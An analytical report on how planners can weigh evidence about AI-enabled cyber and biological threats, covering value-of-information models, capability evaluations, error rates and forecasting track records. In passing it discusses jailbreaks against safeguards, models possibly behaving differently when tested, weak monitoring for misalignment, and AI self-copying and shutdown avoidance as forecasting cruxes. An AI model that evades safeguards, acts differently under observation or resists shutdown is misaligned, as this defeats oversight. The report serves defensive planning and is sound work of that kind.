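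The inputs are illustrative, and Barrett calls the model "notional". He assumes that each measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risks it addresses, and bases the probability of nuclear war only loosely on published estimates. He doesn't account for the fact that stored food could also help in a pandemic, or that people can eat it before it expires, which would recover much of the cost. He also leaves out budget limits, although a planner with $10 billion can't buy the stockpile, however cost-effective it is.

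But the effect of scope does not depend on his numbers. A health ministry that assessed only AI-enabled cyberattacks would overlook the value of backup power during storms, and might buy a tailored defence that it would reject after a wider analysis.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to quantify the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. In each model, the expected yearly loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, the paper divides each attack into steps, such as getting into the network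 and moving around inside it, and assumes that the attacker must complete all of them.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data and expert review. They then took tasks of rising difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each task, they asked what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve it. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, a language model generated estimates in the role of five different experts. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from these estimates to produce a range of possible losses for each level of AI capability.

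In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. The size of the increase is much less certain. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the experts predicted far larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities.

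Murray and colleagues also measured how much the range of possible losses would change if one of the four factors were known for certain. All four contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, and fixing any one of them left much of it in place.

They suggest that evaluators could use such models to find where new benchmarks would reduce uncertainty the most, and focus their work there. This should improve the estimate of risk, but it may be a poor way to improve defence, because the models include no defensive options that a new finding could help choose between. The number of attackers, for example, multiplies the loss in a scenario much as severity did for the ministry. It could affect how much a company spends on security without affecting what it buys. Suppose the company is choosing between stronger authentication, which keeps intruders out, and a segmented network, which confines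 those who get in. It would learn more from finding out which step of the attack AI makes easier.

A value-of-information study based on the models would also need a list of defences, their costs and an estimate of the loss under each. Murray and colleagues say the models could easily include defenders' responses. For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and find comparisons between risks more useful, for example in deciding which to address first.

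### Questions that would change a forecast

These methods estimate the value of answering a question someone has already thought of. Forecasters also look for new questions, and call a question a crux if its answer would greatly change their forecast.

*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, draws 75 questions about AI risk from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, reports that the questions due for an answer in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The sample is small and nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but the result suggests that the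 most popular questions are not the ones that would teach forecasters most.

Cruxes also differ from person to person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more concerned, and a negative one would reassure the worried group. But the two groups mostly found different questions informative, so a funder has to know whose mind a study is supposed to change.

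In CruxBench, their September 2026 test of AI models, Dai and colleagues define the value of a crux as the average reduction in uncertainty about the main question:

Value = H(p) − E[H(p′)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the main event before the crux is answered, and p′ is the probability afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The researchers took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, gave eight models the same news articles, and asked each model to name one crux for each question that would be answered within a given 30-day period. They then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after the crux was answered. Only one of a crux's two possible answers occurs, so they could not score an individual crux fairly and instead averaged over all of a model's questions.

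The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to moving an event's price from 50% to about 57%. Picking moments at random scored 0.007 (a move to about 55%), and picking the largest price movement with hindsight scored 0.129 (about 71%). The test needed questions that were answered after the models' training ended, so it did not use the newest models. Scores correlated closely with general ability, so later models may well do better.

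Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on how much its answer moved the market price. After the Louvre jewel theft, one market question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they did. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had already adjusted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. Someone who commissions threat intelligence could make the same mistake by asking for confirmation of an attack when an earlier sign would have been enough.

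Planners who use AI to list cruxes, the points on which a forecast depends, should also ask more than once. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) identifies a model's cruxes by comparing many of its separate attempts at the same forecast, and finds that a single attempt typically misses many of them.

A question can score high in bits and still not be worth paying to answer. Suppose an answer moves the ministry's probability of C from 0.40 to 0.60, a change of about 0.12 bits. That is more than seven times the best average on CruxBench, but the answer is worth nothing to the ministry because hardening is the best choice at both probabilities. A move from 0.63 to 0.66 is only about 0.003 bits, but it crosses the decision threshold of 0.643, so the ministry gains 12 units by switching to the defence tailored to C.

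### The missing study

A full study of spending on defence against AI-enabled threats would need estimates of how attackers benefit from AI, a list of defences with their costs and their effects against each threat, and a calculation of which unknowns could change the choice of defences. Murray and colleagues supply some of the estimates but do not list defences. Barrett compares tailored and broad protection, but not against AI-enabled threats. CruxBench measures changes in belief without linking them to a spending decision. It is not clear that anyone has published a full study.

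Health researchers have done comparable work on narrower decisions. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response* examined how many intensive-care beds to prepare at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and found several scenarios that were not worth investigating before acting. *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance* weighs the cost of testing sewage for pathogens against its value for deciding when to close down an affected area. Both start from a decision that somebody has to make. A ministry could do the same for AI-enabled threats with rough numbers, by listing the defences it might buy and asking what it would have to learn to choose a different one.

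## How far can capability evaluations be trusted as evidence of a threat?

A ministry looking for evidence about AI-enabled threats would probably start with capability evaluations, since developers and government institutes already run them. The ministry wants to know how much harm people will do with a model. To estimate that from an evaluation score, it has to assume that the score reflects a real ability, that attackers will obtain the model and use it, that they will get past real defences, and that serious damage will follow.

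The probability of a successful attack is found by multiplying the probabilities of these steps. Suppose the ministry gives a 50% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, 60% that attackers would then use it, and 50% that they would get past the defences. The probability of a successful attack is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. Proof that the model has the ability would raise this to 30%, with the other two steps still uncertain. Proof that it lacks the ability would reduce the figure to zero, so a reliable negative result would settle far more. But negative results are harder to establish, because one success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

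### From a score to a real ability

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. No later model can score higher, so the benchmark can no longer show which models are more dangerous. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, points out that Astra scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

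Some of that gap may come from leakage. Explanations of older flaws circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce an answer instead of working it out. The newer flaws may also be harder, and we cannot tell from the two scores which explanation is right. The difference matters to defenders because a model that mostly reproduces old attacks threatens organisations with old, unpatched flaws, while a model that can work out new attacks also threatens organisations that patch promptly.

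Scores can also be too low. Drawing out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, requires good tools, clear instructions and enough computing time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model on simulated attacks against computer networks. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still improving at that limit and would probably have improved further with a higher one. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might therefore get better results from the same model.

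The number of attempts in an evaluation also matters, because someone who can try a hundred times needs only one attempt to work. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Ten failures in a row are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26%.

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI acknowledged that this was weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers in the simulation. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A water company could therefore not have relied on the April result for long.

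Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

### From ability to harm

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but most attackers have to get past them. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving prohibited help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting help within eight attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and OpenAI monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

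Safeguards can fail unnoticed. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, had an eleven-month gap that the company missed at the time. Disclosure of the gap led to a less favourable assessment of one chemical and biological risk, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Attackers also need a motive, which no test of a model can measure. For a biological attack, they also need materials, equipment and practical skill. A model may answer every written question about a virus correctly and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory, so some researchers run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps human participants perform a task.

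Real defences can also stop a model that does well on isolated tasks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra a set of such tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% in evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

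Many real targets, however, are poorly defended. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A carefully secured test network can therefore be harder to break into than the systems a planner has to protect.

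Even when models can carry out attacks, the harm may take time to appear. In September, Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The best model's benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to this harm, which depended more on how cheap the tools had become and how many organisations had neglected basic security.

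### Why "no danger found" may mean little

An evaluation can be wrong in two ways. Its false-negative rate is how often it finds no danger when the danger is real, and its false-positive rate is how often it finds danger when there is none. If D is the dangerous capability, f is the false-negative rate and g is the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after a negative result:

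P(D | no danger found) = P(D) · f / [P(D) · f + (1 − P(D)) · (1 − g)]

Suppose a hospital group estimates a 30% probability that a new model would let ordinary criminals break into networks like its own. It calculates that a round-the-clock security team is worth the cost if this probability is above 20%. It can use one of two tests. Both have a false-positive rate of 5%, but one misses 80% of real dangers and the other misses 10%.

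| Test | Probability of danger beforehand | After "no danger found" | After "danger found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 80% of real dangers | 30% | 27% | 63% |
| Misses 10% of real dangers | 30% | 4% | 89% |

With the insensitive test, the probability that the danger is real and the result is negative is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that there is no danger and the result is negative is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. A negative result therefore leaves the probability of danger at 0.24/0.905, or about 27%. The group should hire the team whether the result is positive or negative, so the test is worth nothing to it. The sensitive test could save the group the cost of the team, because a negative result lowers the probability of danger to 4%.

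The insensitive test could still be useful to a group that starts with a probability of 10% and does not plan to hire anyone. A negative result would change very little, but a positive one would raise the probability to 31% and justify hiring a team.

The first group, starting at 30%, would need four independent negative results from the insensitive test to get below 20%. Testers who used the same budget and tasks would probably miss the same things, so their results would not be independent.

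Nobody knows the true error rates of evaluations for most dangerous capabilities. Testers can estimate the false-negative rate by training a model with a hidden flaw and asking a separate team to find it. Anthropic cites experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think that severe hidden problems in its models are somewhat unlikely. However, finding planted flaws is only indirect evidence, because accidental flaws may be harder to find.

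### The UK's hardest cyber range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published an unusually clear positive result from Zero Energy, its newest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish, and this one represents the office network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

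AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy range had stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weakness planted by its designers for models to find. With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% level, so luck is a poor explanation. The two successful models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

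GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its medians were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Success rates on the range no longer distinguished the two models, but Constantin's figures for time and cost still show a large improvement.

The range lacked several things a real attacker would face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that it had no cloud systems, no real users and no security team watching or responding. The network was also smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and said they did not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

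Zero Energy is strong evidence of an ability but much weaker evidence about attacks on a defended organisation. Irregular's failure to get the earlier Astra model past fully hardened targets does not necessarily contradict it, because "hardened" can describe very different levels of security and the low evasion score measures a skill that mattered little on an unmonitored range.

The NCSC responded on the same day. The summary line of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress has changed the calculation of risk for all organisations. The agency cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. Those that fall short of official security standards are the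 most exposed. It also expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if somebody responds in time. KBY Technologies gives the agency's advice in order of priority:

- Remove internet access from every system that does not need it, and patch the remaining internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor.
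- Use passkeys (a login method that does without passwords) or multi-factor authentication, keep tested backups, and rehearse the response to an attack.

Almost all of this is broad hardening, and the NCSC acknowledged that none of it was new. An organisation that was already doing these things gained little from the evaluation. It was more useful to an organisation that had decided in 2025 to tolerate the risk from an old system, because the NCSC considers risk analyses from that year or earlier probably out of date. The agency also expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, based on an estimated lag of four to six months behind the best models. Boards therefore have a reason to do the work now, even if they trust the safeguards on today's commercial models.

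### When evaluators doubt their own methods

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covers a different danger, misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It notes that the company raised its assessment of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR then reviewed the argument.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. This was their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and its attempts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples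 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their doubt about the methods is in effect a doubt about the false-negative rate. If a method would rate the risk as low whether it was low or high, a low rating is not evidence of low risk. METR could still agree with the conclusion because the limits of the models gave it a separate reason to. But that reason stops applying as models improve, so a planner should not extend the July conclusion to a model released in December.

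Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access when it examined a separate risk, that AI might greatly speed up AI research itself. It had already found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests for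 this risk had saturated by then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that, even with more access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Planners outside the company therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

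### The case for using evaluations anyway

Supporters of testing can accept all these criticisms and still argue that planners need evaluations, because testers can examine a model before its release, whereas incident reports arrive only after an attack. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview came about five months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw from September. That test was direct evidence that automated attacks on poorly defended networks had become possible, though it did not predict that particular rise, since the attackers used cheaper models and familiar weaknesses.

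OpenAI has used test results before they were conclusive. It reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, attack many hardened real-world systems through previously unknown flaws without human help. While developing Astra, OpenAI said early results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it set out steps in response. Preparing before results are conclusive makes sense when tests may often miss dangerous capabilities and unnecessary preparation would do much less harm than being unprepared.

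Trends in evaluation results can also be informative when the absolute level of capability is uncertain. A range without defenders may exaggerate what every model could do in the real world, but it can still show which of two models is better. AISI reports that two years before its April test, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Within eight months, other models were solving Zero Energy every time. Errors in any one test are unlikely to explain improvement across so many.

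A trend can still mislead about the rate of progress. Testers improve their elicitation and raise their budgets, so some of the measured rise may come from better testing. They also have to replace saturated tests with harder ones, which makes results difficult to compare over time. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the Zero Energy test to remain unsolved for much longer. If tests that take five months to build can be solved on first use, evaluators will have trouble keeping a continuous record.

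Evaluators could make their results more useful to planners by testing defences as well as models. In April, AISI planned to include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks in future ranges, which Zero Energy still lacked. Testers could run the same model against two copies of a network, one with a monitoring team and one without, and compare its success rates. The hospital group could then estimate how much its security team would reduce successful attacks, even if it were unsure how many criminals would attack.

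## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities and AI-enabled harm been?

Evaluations cover existing models, so a ministry that needs three years to build a defence also has to rely on forecasts. A forecast of AI-enabled attacks combines predictions of when a model will be able to help attackers, when they will start using that help, and how much harm they will do. Forecasters can be right about one and badly wrong about another, so the accuracy of each prediction needs to be tracked separately.

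### When models reach a capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

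| Benchmark | Content | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Events with a probability of 20% happen about one time in five, so any single row is weak evidence of poor forecasting. It is more worrying that all three errors were in the same direction. But the questions were not independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all three scores, so the errors may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

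Later forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. Spread evenly over 15 years, the 60% forecast amounts to only 4% a year. Differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so a planner who consults only one expert may get an unusual answer.

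Forecasters have since moved towards faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a separate survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a group is reacting too slowly.

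### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached particular capabilities by early 2026.

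The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to correct faulty laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar estimates.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second capability covered by the study. Most participants' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, and the test measured exactly what they had been asked to predict.

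This does not mean that the annual risk is now 1.5%. That figure depends on a link between answering written questions and helping someone cause an epidemic, which the study did not test. Participants who thought the result was years away may also have based their higher estimate on a world in which AI was more advanced in every other way. They might give a lower figure now that they know which model passed the test and what else it could do.

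The median expert in the study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and if the most advanced models had closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks. The closed-weights condition would not be met if open-weight models had the same ability.

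### The NCSC's forecasts to 2027

The NCSC has forecast both the spread of AI to attackers and the resulting harm. Its assessments use the British government's scale of probability terms, on which "unlikely" means about 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. The table compares the main judgements in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, with events up to early December 2026.

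| Judgement | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| More state and non-state attackers will gain access to AI tools for breaking into systems | Highly likely | Correct |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | Highly likely | Correct about methods |
| AI will make cyber threats more frequent and more intense | Almost certain | Probably correct, but only since September 2026 |
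| All defenders will have access to AI for cyber security by 2027 | Remote chance (5% or less) | Has not happened |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences do not keep up | Realistic possibility | Unclear |
| Attackers will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | Models have done this in simulations, but not reliably against well-defended networks |

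The agency predicted the spread of AI tools among attackers well. It expected most attackers to repurpose commercial and open models, and skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service. Attackers have since turned to cheap open models, as it predicted. Martin reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, a hacking tool of a kind originally meant for security testers, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

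Forecasts of harm are harder to score. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. In its review for the previous year, the agency counted 429 incidents and rated 204 as nationally significant. The figures may not be comparable if the agency changed its categories, but through August they show no sign of the predicted increase.

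Evidence of harm also arrives late. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said on 3 November that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks since September. Anyone who had scored the forecast at the start of November would have marked it down for a lack of attacks, even though the attacks were already under way.

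The NCSC judged fully automated attacks unlikely and wrote that skilled attackers would still have to be involved. Models have since broken into the Zero Energy test network from start to finish without human help, so the forecast looks wrong about capability, though it may still be right about attacks on real, defended organisations. Even a clear miss would be weak evidence about the agency's judgement, because events it calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten.

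In November 2026 the NCSC published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The agency's annual review, released around the same time, called it highly likely that by 2028 AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations. Computer Weekly reports a further judgement that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology on a large scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals.

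The ransomware prediction is easier to check than a general claim that attacks will become more effective, because a single attack anywhere in the country could confirm it. Investigators may still have trouble telling whether criminals used AI to write the malware. Needing only one attack also makes the prediction easy to fulfil. A hospital group deciding how much to spend on backups needs to know how many attacks to expect and what they would cost, and the prediction includes neither estimate.

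### Why rare harms are hard to check

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance happen. Checking this takes many outcomes, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 20% chance each will see none of them happen about 11% of the time. Four of the NCSC's confident judgements have held up so far, but a source that was right only half the time would get four in a row right one time in 16.

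A forecast can also be calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives every hospital the average risk of an attack may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help decide which hospitals to protect first.

Forecasts of very rare events may take centuries to check. Suppose a planner wants to know whether the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is about equally likely in both cases (99.7% and 98.5%), so it provides almost no evidence. It would take about 190 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one.

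Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1.5% chance when the true probability is 0.3%, this fivefold error worsens their expected score on that question by only 0.012², or about 0.00014, which would barely affect a tournament's rankings.

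One way around this is to find people who forecast well on questions that resolve soon, then ask them about rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to try this with its current panel, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But Williams, writing with the institute about the 2022 tournament, notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions, and that nobody knows whether their skill carries over to long-range ones.

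The tournament's forecasts about disease depended heavily on who was asked. The median biological-risk expert gave a 1.01% probability that a pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, about 84 times the median superforecaster's 0.012%. Only seven of these experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some participants through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts may have been more worried than others in their field.

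### Should planners use these probabilities at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Forecasters have no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as insurers count car crashes, and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the risk. They must rely on personal judgement, and scoring them on ordinary events cannot show how well they judge extremely rare ones. Stating their guesses as precise numbers may make the guesses seem more reliable than they are.

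The usual reply is that planners cannot avoid probabilities, because every budget implies some. A health ministry that buys no vaccine against a virus is acting as if the threat were too unlikely, or too mild, to justify the cost. That estimate is harder to challenge if nobody writes it down. Explicit numbers can also expose mistakes in reasoning. Numerical forecasts from the 2022 tournament showed that experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the overall risk from engineered pathogens but gave fairly similar probabilities for several of the routes to such a disaster, such as a laboratory leak. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind.

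This reply shows that planners need some probability, but not that a survey's median is better than their own guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong when a policy is justified only if a particular tiny probability is correct. It is less persuasive for cybercrime, which it was not meant to address and where forecasters can count thousands of attacks a year. It applies better to deliberate epidemics. For most questions about biological weapons, most of the tournament's forecasters arrived at a past frequency of zero, because they counted only confirmed attacks that had killed enough people to qualify.

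The two sides can also agree on many policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and much broad hardening of defences qualifies. A planner who thinks probabilities are necessary can reach the same policies through break-even analysis.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose an agency forecasts an 80% chance of a major attack on hospitals, the hospitals patch their systems in response, and no attack succeeds. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get, although it may have prevented an attack.

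The NCSC's forecasts to 2028 may be hard to score because new defences could prevent the attacks they predict. The annual review that contains the forecasts also describes a new £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. If no AI-powered ransomware attack on infrastructure has happened by 2028, the agency may have been too pessimistic, or the defences may have worked.

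Forecasters can reduce the problem by making their predictions conditional. In 2025 the NCSC made its judgement about critical systems conditional on defences lagging or staying the same. The biological-risk study likewise collected separate estimates with and without safeguards, so a planner can see what the safeguards might achieve. However, only a forecast whose conditions are met can be checked. If governments require DNA screening, nobody will find out how many epidemics there would have been without it.

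Forecasting can also increase a danger. Participants in the main event of the 2022 tournament had to discuss their reasoning and write it down. The organisers excluded questions about catastrophic pathogens from this event because the discussion might have produced information useful to an attacker. Instead, they used a separate survey that asked for numerical forecasts without explanations. This was probably safer, but it left planners with less explanation of why the two groups disagreed so much.

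### How much error to allow for

Planners should assume that published forecasts of when AI will reach a capability are more likely to be too late than too early. In all five cases above (the three benchmarks, the virology test and the Millennium problem), AI did better or arrived sooner than the median forecaster expected. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would put the chance of this happening again at 6/7, or about 86%. However, the cases overlap and people are more likely to publicise surprises, so 75% is a more cautious estimate. If a panel's median date for a test result is 2032, a planner might therefore allow a 75% chance that it comes earlier. This allowance applies to test results, and a model can do much better on tests than it does when helping a real attacker.

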